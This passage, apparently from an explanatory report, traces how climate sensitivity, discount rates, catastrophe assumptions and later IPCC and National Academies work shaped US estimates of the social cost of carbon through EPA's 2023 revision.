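Lowering the median ECS changes the social cost of carbon substantially, though less than using the higher discount rate or FUND alone. Changing the distribution's shape while keeping the median fixed has a small effect.

Gillingham and colleagues varied ECS, population growth and productivity growth in six models. All six estimated warming, and three (DICE, FUND and WITCH) also estimated the SCC. Differences between models explained only 6 percent of the variance in the temperature in 2100, but 83 percent of the variance in the SCC. Variation in the three inputs explained the rest. DICE and WITCH use similar damage functions, while FUND's is much lower and gave an SCC about a tenth as large as theirs.

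That 83 percent understates how much ECS matters, because the team used the narrow Olsen curve. They also doubled the standard deviation of each input in turn, which for ECS gives a value close to the working group's 1.6 °C. Uncertainty about temperature in 2100 rose by 40 percent when they doubled the standard deviation for ECS, by 62 percent for productivity growth, and by 6 percent for population growth. They described the SCC as moderately sensitive to the spread of ECS, and productivity growth as the least carefully studied of the three inputs.

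A more recent study gives climate uncertainty a larger role. Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, replaced the climate part of DICE with a better one and ran it with 1,001 combinations of climate settings, all consistent with observed warming and the IPCC's assessed ranges. They did this for three scenarios with different discount rates:

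| Scenario | Discount rate | Median SCC | 5th to 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE "optimal" policy | 3.1% | $26 | $15 to $44 | 2.9 |
| Well below 2 °C | 1.4% | $439 | $237 to $934 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 °C with overshoot | 0.6% | $1,759 | $821 to $4,434 | 5.4 |

The paper's headline result, a fivefold spread from climate uncertainty alone, applies to the last row. At a discount rate of about 3 percent, which the working group used for its central value, the spread is threefold. In the working group's DICE results for the IMAGE projection, the spread was almost fivefold. The versions of DICE differ, but the comparison suggests that a climate model tied to observations leaves less room for extreme values.

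Only part of this spread comes from ECS. In the "optimal" scenario, the correlation between ECS and the SCC is 0.51, so ECS accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The cooling effect of today's aerosols is a slightly better predictor. The other two scenarios have lower discount rates, which give more weight to long-run warming, so the correlation with ECS rises to 0.74 and ECS accounts for just over half of the variation.

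The median SCC rises by a factor of almost 70 across the scenarios. Smith and colleagues chose the lower discount rates so that the model would meet the temperature targets, and said the rates need not be economically meaningful, so this factor doesn't measure reasonable disagreement. It does show that the discount rate affects the SCC in two ways, by setting the value of future damage and by determining how much a high ECS matters.

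Richard Tol, the creator of FUND, compared the economic inputs with one another. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, analyzed 14,152 published SCC estimates from 446 papers. The analysis did not include ECS. These are the effects on the SCC, converted from tons of carbon to tons of carbon dioxide:

| Change in assumption | Median SCC | 95th percentile of SCC |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting the future for its own sake by 1 more percentage point a year | −$18 | −$90 |
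| Damage at 2.5 °C of warming higher by 1 percent of world output | +$5 | +$33 |

The sizes of the steps are arbitrary, so the rows alone don't rank the two inputs. The ranking depends on how widely the assumptions vary in practice. For the first input, published studies cluster at rates of 0, 1, 1.5 and 3 percent. Going from 0 to 3 percent would reduce the median SCC by about $54 a ton, two and a half times the working group's central value (though Tol's figures are in 2024 dollars and apply to emissions in 2025).

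## What became of catastrophic outcomes along the way?

In the working group's DICE runs, replacing a single ECS of 3 °C with the full distribution raised the average SCC by only 13 percent. That is a surprisingly small increase, given that the distribution puts the chance of an ECS above 6 °C at one in eleven. Discounting and the climate's slow response explain part of this result, and the group's and modelers' assumptions about the worst outcomes explain the rest.

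"Catastrophe" can mean a very high temperature, an abrupt change in the climate system such as the collapse of an ice sheet, or a very large loss of human welfare. One of these doesn't guarantee another. An ice sheet might take centuries to collapse, and moderate warming could be ruinous if societies cope with it badly.

### The limits at 10 °C and 2300

Before any model ran, the 10 °C limit on ECS had removed about 8 percent of the fitted curve, including some extreme outcomes. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon presented this limit as a constraint from the IPCC, not as a judgment about catastrophe.

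The limit made little difference in DICE. With the IMAGE projection and a 3 percent discount rate, the 99th percentile of the SCC is $82, which corresponds to an ECS of about 9 °C. If the group had kept the discarded 8 percent of draws and each had given an SCC of $100, the average would have risen from $35.80 to about $41.

One reason is that the climate responds slowly when ECS is high. In the one-box model, a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide causes 4.5 °C of warming after 50 years if ECS is 10 °C, and only 5.2 °C if ECS is 20 °C.

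The end date of 2300 mattered even less at the group's discount rates. At 3 percent, $100 of damage in 2301 is worth about 2 cents in 2010. At 1.4 percent, the rate the economist Nicholas Stern used in a 2006 review for the British government, it is worth $1.75. The group noted that under assumptions like Stern's, more than 90 percent of expected damages occur after 2200, so the time limit was harmless only because the group had chosen higher discount rates.

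### What the models assumed about high temperatures

Economists had some evidence about the effects of 2 or 3 °C of warming and almost none about 7 °C. Nordhaus calibrated DICE's damage curve at 2.5 °C and extended it to higher temperatures. The working group warned that estimates for much higher temperatures were "far more uncertain," but used them unchanged.

The next table shows how much the extension matters. Each rule assumes that 2.5 °C of warming costs 2 percent of world output. The first three use exponents from the range in PAGE, and the fourth has the general form of the damage function in DICE. The fifth is an alternative that the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman preferred for high temperatures in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

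| Rule | Loss at 2.5 °C | Loss at 5 °C | Loss at 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to warming | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Proportional to its square | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| Proportional to its cube | 2% | 16% | 128% |
| Output divided by 1 + a × warming² | 2% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Output multiplied by e^(−b × warming²) | 2% | 8% | 28% |

Observing losses at 2.5 °C of warming would not show which of these rules is correct, but at 10 °C the losses they predict range from a mild setback to more than the world's entire output. Under the DICE form, a world 10 °C warmer would still produce three-quarters of what it would have produced without warming.

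High temperatures also had limited influence on the results. At a 3 percent discount rate, about 55 percent of the SCC in DICE comes from years in which warming is 3 °C or less. At a 5 percent discount rate, the share is about 80 percent.

The three models also differed in whether they included a separate catastrophe. These are their results for the IMAGE projection at a 3 percent discount rate:

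| Model | Treatment of catastrophe | Average SCC | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | Expected loss added to ordinary damage | $35.80 | $70.80 | $82.10 |
| PAGE | Random event above a temperature threshold | $39.50 | $142.40 | $327.40 |
| FUND | None | $8.20 | $39.70 | $90.30 |

Nordhaus based the catastrophe term in DICE on a survey of experts that he published in 1994. The term is an expected value, so a 4 percent chance of losing a quarter of world output, for example, enters the model as a certain loss of 1 percent. This preserves the average loss, but no run of DICE includes a catastrophe.

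Only some PAGE runs include a catastrophe. Once warming passes a threshold, the probability of a catastrophe rises with temperature. The threshold, the rate of increase and the size of the loss all vary randomly between runs. The working group thought PAGE's high-end results potentially offered the best insight into the social cost of carbon (SCC) in a catastrophic future. The group's 95th-percentile estimate of the SCC, averaged over the five projections, was $113 in PAGE and $58 in DICE.

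The catastrophe term explains only part of that gap, because PAGE also has an uncertain damage exponent and responds more strongly to a high ECS. The group did not run PAGE with the catastrophe term switched off, which would have isolated its effect.

Tol listed extreme climate scenarios among the "big unknowns" that FUND omits. A high ECS still affects FUND through ordinary damages, some of which depend on how fast the temperature rises.

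### The $65 value as a stand-in for risk aversion

Most people would pay more to avoid a small chance of ruin than a large chance of a minor loss, even if both cost the same on average. Economists call this risk aversion. The working group left it out of its calculations and said that what to assume about it was a key unanswered question. It added the fourth SCC value, the 95th percentile at a 3 percent discount rate, largely because of this concern.

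A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. Its coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 2, which both Weitzman and Nordhaus have used, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Each risk below has an expected loss of 0.5 percent of consumption, and the last column shows the most that someone with a coefficient of 2 would pay to eliminate it.

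| Chance of the loss | Share of consumption lost | Highest payment, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.56% | 90% | 4.8% |
| 0.505% | 99% | 33% |
| 0.5005% | 99.9% | 83% |

For moderate losses, risk aversion hardly matters. For near-total losses it determines the answer.

A 95th percentile is a poor substitute for this calculation because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5 percent of outcomes are. If every estimate above $64.90 had been ten times as large, the fourth value would still have been $64.90. The fourth value shows regulators that the damage could be about three times the central value, but no calculation had shown that risk-averse people would pay that much.

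The group had some reason to leave out risk aversion, because OMB's guidance told analysts to generally assume that society is risk-neutral unless an agency justified another assumption. But the group also cited work by Anthoff, Tol and Yohe, who used the FUND model and found that the assumed degree of risk aversion affected the SCC at least as much as the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The group planned to keep investigating.

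### Tipping points that changed no dollar value

The working group's document does contain expert probabilities for abrupt changes in the climate. In 2005 and 2006, Kriegler and colleagues asked specialists how likely several tipping points were at different levels of warming. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system starts to shift into a very different state. The experts gave ranges instead of single probabilities, and the group printed the averages:

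| Tipping point | Years until full effect | 0.5–1.5 °C more by 2100 | 1.5–3 °C more | 3–5 °C more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganization of Atlantic Ocean circulation | About 100 | 0–18% | 6–39% | 18–67% |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | At least 300 | 8–39% | 33–73% | 67–96% |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | At least 300 | 5–41% | 10–63% | 33–88% |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | About 50 | 2–46% | 14–84% | 41–94% |
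| Stronger El Niño cycle | About 100 | 1–13% | 6–32% | 19–49% |
| Dieback of northern forests | About 50 | 13–43% | 20–81% | 34–91% |

None of these ranges affected an SCC value. The group had not changed any of the models' damage assumptions. The table appears after the SCC values, in a discussion of evidence the models might not capture. The group hoped researchers would fill such gaps over time.

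The group did compare the ranges with the models. At 2.5 °C of warming, the assumed probability of a catastrophe is 4 percent in DICE and near zero in PAGE. Kriegler and colleagues put the probability of crossing at least one of their main tipping points at no less than 16 to 36 percent if the world is about 2 to 4 °C warmer than before industrialization. But the group pointed out that these are different events. A catastrophe in the models is an economic disaster, and crossing a tipping point need not cause one.

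To get a dollar value from the table, the group would have needed to know how much each event would cost the economy, when it would happen, and how much one more ton of carbon dioxide would raise its probability. The economic cost alone could outweigh the other two. If a reorganized Atlantic circulation cost 1 percent of world output and had an 18 percent probability, the expected loss would be 0.18 percent of output. If it cost 10 percent and had a 67 percent probability, the expected loss would be 6.7 percent, 37 times as much. The ice sheets pose another problem because a collapse that began in 2100 would not finish until 2400 or later, at least a century after the models stopped.

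### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A year before the group published its values, Weitzman argued from four premises that calculations of this kind could miss the most important part of the problem.

1. **Extreme warming has a meaningful probability.** Weitzman averaged 22 studies cited by the IPCC and got about a 5 percent chance of an ECS above 7 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10 °C. Warming could also release carbon from thawing soils, which the usual definition of ECS leaves out. Adding an estimate of this effect (0.067) to the feedback factor turns 7 °C into 11.5 °C and 10 °C into 22.6 °C. Weitzman rounded these to a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates."
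2. **Limited experience can't reveal how rare the extremes are.** Suppose that outcomes follow a normal curve, but scientists must estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. They then have to average over many possible spreads, some of them very wide. The result is a Student's t-distribution, whose tail is "fat," meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially.
3. **An extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero.** This follows from the standard formula for risk aversion.
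4. **Nobody knows an upper limit on the damage.**

Together these premises imply that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of future consumption. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

The proof is a race between two quantities. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and y its natural logarithm. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, one more unit of consumption is worth 1/C², which equals e^(−2y). The expected value multiplies this by the probability density of y and adds up the results. For illustration, suppose that the density in the lower tail is proportional to 1/|y|¹⁰:

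| Share of consumption left | y | Value of one more unit | Relative density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | −1 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 0.7% | −5 | 22,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 |
| 0.005% | −10 | 490 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.05 |
| 0.0000002% | −20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10 trillion | 23,000 |

As consumption falls, the probability at first falls faster than the value rises, so their product shrinks. Below about 0.7 percent of today's consumption, the product starts to grow and keeps growing. With a normal curve, the probability would fall fast enough to keep the total finite.

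In this example, the infinite total comes entirely from futures in which almost nothing is left. Weitzman set a floor under consumption, based on how much people pay to reduce their risk of death, and did not claim that anyone should pay an infinite amount. If the value of a life is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1 percent of today's level. If the value is 1,000 times, as it might be for civilization as a whole, the floor is 0.1 percent. These floors correspond to the last two rows of the table on risk aversion. A floor makes the total finite, but the answer depends on the floor's level, which nobody can measure. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 percent raises the payment to avoid a half-percent chance of disaster from 33 to 83 percent of consumption.

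The group's 10 °C limit has the same difficulty. By Weitzman's definition, any distribution with an upper limit has a thin tail, so cutting off the fat-tailed Roe–Baker curve at 10 °C made it thin-tailed. Weitzman argued that even a true physical limit on temperature would not solve the problem, because the damage at high temperatures would still be almost completely unknown.

### Nordhaus's reply and two tests

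In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In another paper on tail events, he attributed the infinite expected loss to the combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure.

Some of the dispute concerned climate change itself. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, responded to three objections:

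- **The 22 studies.** Nordhaus preferred to treat them as repeated observations of the same quantity, which would shrink the tail. Weitzman considered them different models with different methods, and thought that even a 2 percent chance of an ECS above 6.4 °C would be disturbing.
- **The formula for risk aversion.** Nordhaus objected that it can produce extreme results. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same formula in DICE.
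- **Changing course later.** Nordhaus argued that governments could learn more and cut emissions faster if disaster approached. Weitzman answered that about 35 percent of added carbon dioxide remains in the air after 100 years and about 20 percent after 1,000.

The third objection matters most for policy, and neither economist settled it. The slow warming under a very high ECS gives governments time to notice. But they may notice only after emitting gas they can't remove, and Weitzman called it an open question whether they could learn enough in time.

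The first two exchanges support Weitzman's more modest claim, that the results depend on choices about extremes which the evidence can't settle. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many different formulas for extreme damage and tell officials how much the answers varied. The working group varied the discount rate and the projections but used one ECS curve and, for each model, one set of damage assumptions.

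The group also cited two numerical tests that used simplified models. Newbold and Daigneault confirmed that people might pay a large premium to avoid catastrophe, but found that the benefits of cutting emissions depended heavily on the shape of the ECS distribution and on the damage at high temperatures. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, used a gamma distribution for ECS and an uncertain level of damage, and in most cases found only a modest premium. A gamma distribution has a thin tail, which made a large premium less likely.

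The group concluded from this disagreement that the question needed more research before agencies could account for such risks. It had relied on Newbold and Daigneault's survey of studies when choosing its ECS curve, but it did not use their risk premiums in the SCC.

### Pindyck's case for asking experts directly

Despite that modest result, Pindyck argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that the models were "close to useless" for policy analysis. He thought the group had done the best it could on ECS with limited information, though it had probably understated the uncertainty. He mainly criticized the damage functions, which he described as made up, with no basis in theory or data.

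Nordhaus had supported his calibration by citing an IPCC statement that 4 °C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of world output. Pindyck pointed out that the IPCC took those figures from its own survey of several integrated assessment models, so the support was partly circular. He also argued that warming probably slows economic growth instead of only reducing output in a given year, so the harm would increase the longer the slowdown lasted.

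Pindyck considered the possibility of catastrophe the main reason the SCC might be high, but the models provided no information about it. He compared the problem to nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No model could estimate the probability of such a war, but analysts could still weigh plausible probabilities and losses when judging arms control agreements. He suggested doing the same for climate change, using estimates that a range of economists and climate scientists would accept.

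Pindyck (2016), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, put this into practice with a survey of researchers who had published on climate change. He asked them how likely climate change was to reduce world output by various amounts in 50 years, whatever the cause, and how far emissions would have to fall to avoid the extreme outcomes. He then calculated:

average SCC = present value of the damage avoided ÷ total emissions reduction needed

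The paper uses a hypothetical expert to show why extreme outcomes dominate the expected loss. This expert gives a 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent of output and a 4 percent chance of losing half. These two outcomes together have only a 9 percent probability but account for almost 60 percent of the expected loss.

Many of the experts Pindyck surveyed saw at least a 20 percent chance that climate change would reduce output by 20 percent or more. Their answers implied a social cost of carbon above $200 per ton overall, with about $170 based on economists' answers and $300 or more based on climate scientists'. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only respondents who were highly confident in their answers, the estimate fell to between $80 and $100.

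These figures are not directly comparable with the working group's $21. They are averages over a very large cut in emissions, while the group estimated the damage from one more ton. The survey didn't avoid curve-fitting either. Pindyck fitted distributions to each expert's handful of probabilities, and one fitted to the hypothetical expert's answers has such a fat tail that its mean is infinite. (It describes the logarithm of the loss in output, so the loss itself can't exceed 100 percent.)

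Defenders of the models can also point out that experts may get their opinions from the same models, as Pindyck acknowledged. He answered that the models depend on expert opinion anyway, with the modeler as the only expert. His answer is fair, and the catastrophe term in DICE, which came from a survey, supports it. But a model keeps its assumptions separate, so if scientists revise ECS, an analyst can change that input and rerun the model, whereas a survey about total losses would have to be repeated.

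Other economists kept the models but changed their assumptions. In a 2015 article, Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern modified Nordhaus's DICE model to let warming affect growth, make damage rise more steeply and give more weight to climate risk. The optimal policy in DICE then became strong cuts in emissions instead of the modest ones usually associated with the model. This result counters the charge that such models must ignore catastrophe, but it also supports Pindyck's complaint that modelers can get almost any result they want.

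The government agencies chose to repair their approach rather than replace it. ICF International's *Improving the Assessment and Valuation of Climate Change Impacts* (2011) summarizes two workshops that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy held in late 2010 and early 2011. Participants said that existing studies neglected unlikely, high-impact outcomes, and suggested trying other damage functions. They also proposed a simple, deliberately broad estimate of total damage as a possible upper bound on the SCC.

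Pindyck wanted the government to use a number in the meantime. In 2013 he repeated an argument he had made elsewhere for a carbon tax at roughly the working group's value, which lawmakers could raise or lower as they learned more.

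## What happened when the IPCC changed its range?

In 2010 the working group recommended revisiting its estimates regularly as the science and the models improved. Three years later the IPCC gave it a reason to do so. The panel's Fifth Assessment Report, published in September 2013, made a new statement about ECS:

| | 2007 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" range | 2 to 4.5 °C | 1.5 to 4.5 °C |
| Best estimate | About 3 °C | None |
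| Low values | "Very likely" above 1.5 °C | "Extremely unlikely" (at most 5 percent) below 1 °C |
| High values | Well above 4.5 °C "cannot be excluded" | "Very unlikely" (at most 10 percent) above 6 °C |

The new statement included a number for the upper tail, which the group had lacked in 2010. But it dropped the 3 °C figure that the group had used as its median. The panel said it could not give a best estimate because different lines of evidence gave different values.

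Anyone refitting the curve would have had to choose a median without guidance from the IPCC. The next table shows how much that choice matters, using three log-normal distributions that satisfy everything in the 2013 statement. The last column applies the group's DICE results for the IMAGE projection at a 3 percent discount rate. With those results, the 2010 curve gives an average SCC of $35.80. The calculations in the table are rough and are not the group's own.

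| Median ECS | Probability of 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Below 1 °C | Above 6 °C | Average SCC in DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 73% | 5% | 0.4% | About $20 |
| 2.5 °C | 68% | 5% | 6% | About $28 |
| 3 °C | 67% | 2% | 10% | About $34 |

The wider range gives almost the same SCC as the log-normal candidate did under the old range if the median is 3 °C, but an SCC about 40 percent lower if the median is 2 °C. The lack of a best estimate therefore mattered much more than the half-degree change in the range.

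The group's existing curve also satisfied the IPCC's 2013 statement, so the group could keep it. The curve gives a 78 percent probability to values from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, almost none to values below 1 °C, and 9 percent to values above 6 °C.

### The curve stayed and the number rose

The group's first update came in May 2013, four months before the new statement. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon switched to newer versions of DICE, FUND and PAGE but kept its projections, discount rates and ECS curve. After minor corrections in November 2013 and July 2015, these were the values for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars:

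| Discount rate and statistic | 2010 estimate | Updated estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, average | $7 | $12 | 71% |
| 3 percent, average | $26 | $42 | 62% |
| 2.5 percent, average | $42 | $62 | 48% |
| 3 percent, 95th percentile | $81 | $123 | 52% |

All of the increase came from changes the modelers had made. In DICE, the share of atmospheric carbon that moves into the shallow ocean each decade fell from 18.9 to 12 percent, so more of each ton stayed in the air. Nordhaus also added separate damages from rising seas and recalibrated the other damages, but these changes slightly lowered the group's estimates because most of the extra harm comes in the distant future.

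In PAGE, Hope made less optimistic assumptions about how well societies adapt, which he estimated raised the SCC by about 30 percent. He also lowered the temperature at which a catastrophe becomes possible and increased the loss it would cause.

FUND's developers capped the savings from lower heating bills, which the old formula had let grow without limit in some runs. The cap accounts for a significant part of FUND's increase. They also made the simulated planet warm faster when ECS is high, by reducing how much a higher ECS slows the approach to the final temperature. The same draw from the same ECS curve therefore caused damage sooner, so discounting reduced it less.

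Many people who commented on the estimates wanted a new curve. Some cited the IPCC's 2013 range, and others cited individual studies, such as one by Otto and colleagues that found a lower ECS. In its July 2015 reply, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) said that relying on any single study, even one in the middle of the range, would leave out relevant information. It preferred a synthesis like the IPCC's, and noted that the IPCC had already considered Otto and colleagues' results. But it didn't adopt the 2013 range. It said it would first seek outside advice, including on whether to use that range in its next update.

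This position was reasonable, but it conveniently let the group cite the IPCC to reject the low studies while its own curve kept a median that the IPCC no longer endorsed.

### Why the National Academies advised against refitting

The group asked the National Academies whether it should update the ECS distribution to match the 2013 statement, whether it should use a different type of distribution from Roe–Baker, and how it could describe the uncertainty in its estimates more clearly. The committee had six months to answer, before a longer study of the whole method.

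The committee answered no to the first two questions, for several reasons. Changing ECS alone might not improve the match with TCR and the other short-term measures that it considered more useful. The three models also differed in other parts of their climate calculations, which a new ECS curve would not change. The work would also take staff away from more lasting improvements.

The physical argument is that much of the slow warming that distinguishes a high ECS from a low one never happens after a single emission. ECS is defined for a carbon dioxide concentration that doubles and then stays constant, but the gas from a single emission gradually leaves the air. About 80 percent remains after 5 years, 60 percent after 20 and 40 percent after 100. Meanwhile the deep ocean slowly warms, which by itself would raise the surface temperature. The two effects roughly cancel, so after the initial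 warming from an extra pulse, the temperature stays nearly level for a century or more.

Whether it is more useful to learn TCR or ECS also depends on the discount rate. The National Academies cited a study by Otto and colleagues (a different one from their ECS estimate) of which measurement would most reduce uncertainty about the SCC. For a quadratic damage function and moderate emissions, learning TCR was more useful if the discount rate was at least about 1 percentage point above the growth rate of consumption. The working group projected growth of only 0.5 to 0.9 percent a year after 2100, so even its lowest discount rate, 2.5 percent, was more than 1 point above growth.

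Scientists also disagreed less about TCR. The IPCC lowered its probability of a TCR above 3 °C from 10 to 5 percent between its 2007 and 2013 reports, partly because new evidence pointed to weaker cooling from aerosols. Lewis and Curry, who criticized the IPCC on ECS, found almost the same range for TCR as the IPCC.

The committee concluded that the change in the "likely" range should have a "minimal impact" on the SCC. This conclusion is sound for the climate, but less so for the models the government was using. The committee itself noted that studies had found those models' SCC estimates relatively sensitive to ECS, partly because of how the models used it. Reruns with Otto and colleagues' ECS distribution had lowered the SCC by 35 percent or more. A new distribution with a lower median could have changed the official SCC substantially, even if a better climate model would have shown a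 smaller change.

This supports the committee's advice to repair the climate calculation first. It also means the advice had a drawback, because the old median stayed in use in models that gave ECS too much influence.

The National Academies suggested a common climate "module" instead of a new curve. The module would be a single set of equations that turned emissions into temperatures for all the damage calculations. In August 2016 the working group issued another revision, which left the carbon values and the ECS curve unchanged and expanded the discussion of uncertainty as the committee had advised.

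### A module in place of a curve

The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) described what such a module should do. It should agree with current science, represent uncertainty, and be simple enough for others to reproduce. It should also handle other gases, such as methane. To check the first requirement, the committee proposed comparing the module with comprehensive climate models in a set of standard experiments:

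- Raise carbon dioxide by 1 percent a year and record the warming when it has doubled.
- Quadruple carbon dioxide at once and follow the temperature for centuries.
- Plot warming against cumulative emissions, which should give a nearly straight line.
- Release 100 billion tons of carbon in one year and see how quickly the temperature peaks.
- Run the module with past emissions and several future scenarios, as a final check.

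DICE, FUND and PAGE each lacked at least one element needed to pass. None of them had the quick initial warming, over less than a decade, that comprehensive models show. DICE also left out how warming weakens the ability of land and ocean to absorb carbon.

As an example of a model that would pass, the committee chose FaIR (Finite Amplitude Impulse Response), a small extension of a model the IPCC had used to compare greenhouse gases. FaIR works in three steps:

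1. It divides each year's carbon dioxide emissions into four portions, which leave the air at different speeds. All four leave more slowly as the planet warms and as the land and ocean fill with carbon.
2. It converts the remaining carbon dioxide into a forcing, and adds the forcing from other gases and aerosols.
3. It calculates the warming as the sum of a fast part, associated with the upper ocean, and a slow part, associated with the deep ocean.

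The third step amounts to two of the "one-box" models described earlier, added together. In the committee's example, the response time is 4.1 years for the fast part and 229 years for the slow part. By the time carbon dioxide has doubled at 1 percent a year, the fast part has reached 94 percent of its final warming and the slow part 14 percent. This gives two simple equations:

ECS = fast + slow

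TCR = 0.94 × fast + 0.14 × slow

An analyst can therefore set ECS and TCR separately, which a one-box model with a fixed heat capacity does not allow. The next table uses these equations to compare how two planets, both with a TCR of 1.6 °C, respond to a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. Their ECS values come from the ends of the committee's range for the ratio of TCR to ECS, 0.45 to 0.75.

| Years after doubling | ECS 2.1 °C | ECS 3.6 °C |
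|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.7 °C | 1.6 °C |
| 50 | 1.7 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 100 | 1.8 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 500 | 2.1 °C | 3.3 °C |

For the first 50 years the two planets are almost indistinguishable, although one has an ECS 1.5 °C higher than the other.

Like the working group in 2010, the committee had to turn the IPCC's words into distributions, but it read "likely" differently. In its example, it gave the 2013 TCR range of 1 to 2.5 °C a probability of about 90 percent, as most of the supporting studies did, rather than two-thirds. It then recommended describing the 90 percent ranges of the results as only "likely". This puts the IPCC's allowance for unknown errors in the description of the results instead of in the distribution.

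The method has a drawback for cost-benefit analysis because an average SCC is a single number, and no wording attached to it can show how much including the unknown errors would raise it.

In the committee's example, TCR has a log-normal distribution, and dividing it by the TCR-to-ECS ratio gives a median ECS of about 2.6 °C. The committee said that most of the studies behind the IPCC's ranges had distributions skewed toward high values, but less heavily than the Roe–Baker distribution. It called other readings of the IPCC's ranges defensible, and advised the working group to consult the IPCC's authors and then state its reading openly. It suggested that the group tell the IPCC which quantities it needed, so that future assessments could cover them.

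### The evidence narrows

Two major assessments followed. The first was *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), by Steven Sherwood and 24 other scientists. Several of them, including Annan, Hargreaves, Hegerl, Knutti and Armour, had been on different sides of the earlier debate.

They combined three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century, and the climates of the distant past, both colder and warmer than today's. For each kind, they worked out how probable the evidence would be at different values of climate sensitivity, then multiplied these probabilities together. The IPCC had considered this step too uncertain in 2007. Multiplying the probabilities narrows the range substantially, because a value has to fit all three kinds of evidence to remain probable. An ECS of 6 °C might be compatible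 with the observed warming if aerosols had offset enough of the warming from greenhouse gases, but it fits the ice-age evidence poorly.

Multiplying is valid only if the kinds of evidence don't share errors, and the old objection to Annan and Hargreaves's 2006 estimate was that its evidence might. Sherwood and colleagues examined possible connections between the kinds of evidence and repeated the calculation with different assumptions, including a uniform prior for climate sensitivity. Their main 5th to 95th percentile range was 2.3 to 4.7 °C, and the ranges under the other assumptions stayed between 2.0 and 5.7 °C.

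In its Sixth Assessment Report, in 2021, the IPCC drew on this work but made its own judgment. It restored the best estimate of 3 °C, gave a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C, and for the first time added a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C. It was less confident in the 5 °C limit than in the 2 °C limit.

| | Working group, 2010 | Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | IPCC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.7 °C | 2.3 °C | 2 °C |
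| 17th percentile | 2.1 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Median or best estimate | 3.0 °C | 3.1 °C | 3 °C |
| 83rd percentile | 4.8 °C | 3.9 °C | 4 °C |
| 95th percentile | 7.1 °C | 4.7 °C | 5 °C |

(The last column treats the ends of the IPCC's two ranges as percentiles, and the 17th and 83rd percentiles in the first column come from the reconstructed curve.)

The center of the IPCC's range has hardly moved since 2007, but the 2010 curve no longer fits. It gives only a 72 percent probability to values from 2 to 5 °C, to which the panel now assigns at least 90 percent. This "very likely" range corresponds to feedback factors from 0.40 to 0.76. For a normal curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.185 in 2010. The new range is still skewed, with its upper limit twice as far from 3 °C as its lower limit. The log-normal candidate that the working group rejected in favor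 of Roe–Baker has the same asymmetry.

The 2021 statement also leaves much less to the analyst's judgment. The 2007 statement was consistent with either a 5 percent or a 28 percent probability of an ECS above 4.5 °C. The 2021 statement limits the probability of an ECS above 5 °C to 10 percent.

Later studies have questioned both ends of the range. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper et al., 2024) accounted for where ice sheets cooled the ocean during the last ice age and reached a combined estimate of 2.9 °C, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) found that low-sensitivity climate models fail to reproduce the growing energy imbalance that satellites have measured since 2001. The first result counts against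 very high values and the second against low ones, so neither gives a strong reason to move the center away from 3 °C. The IPCC has not issued a new range since 2021.

### EPA's 2023 estimates

The federal values took longer to change. In 2021 a reconstituted working group raised the old central value for 2020 from $42 to $51 to account for inflation, and issued it as an interim figure. US carbon values were therefore still based partly on a curve fitted to the IPCC's 2007 statement after the IPCC had replaced that statement twice.

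The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a member of the group, then produced estimates of its own. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced almost every part of the 2010 method:

| | Working group, 2010 | EPA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Population, output and emissions | Five projections, equally weighted | Projections with probabilities, through 2300 |
| Climate | Three models with a common ECS curve | FaIR |
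| Damage | DICE, FUND and PAGE | Two new models and a statistical summary of earlier studies |
| Discount rate | Constant 2.5, 3 or 5 percent | Starts near 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent and varies with economic growth |
| Risk aversion | Left out | Included |

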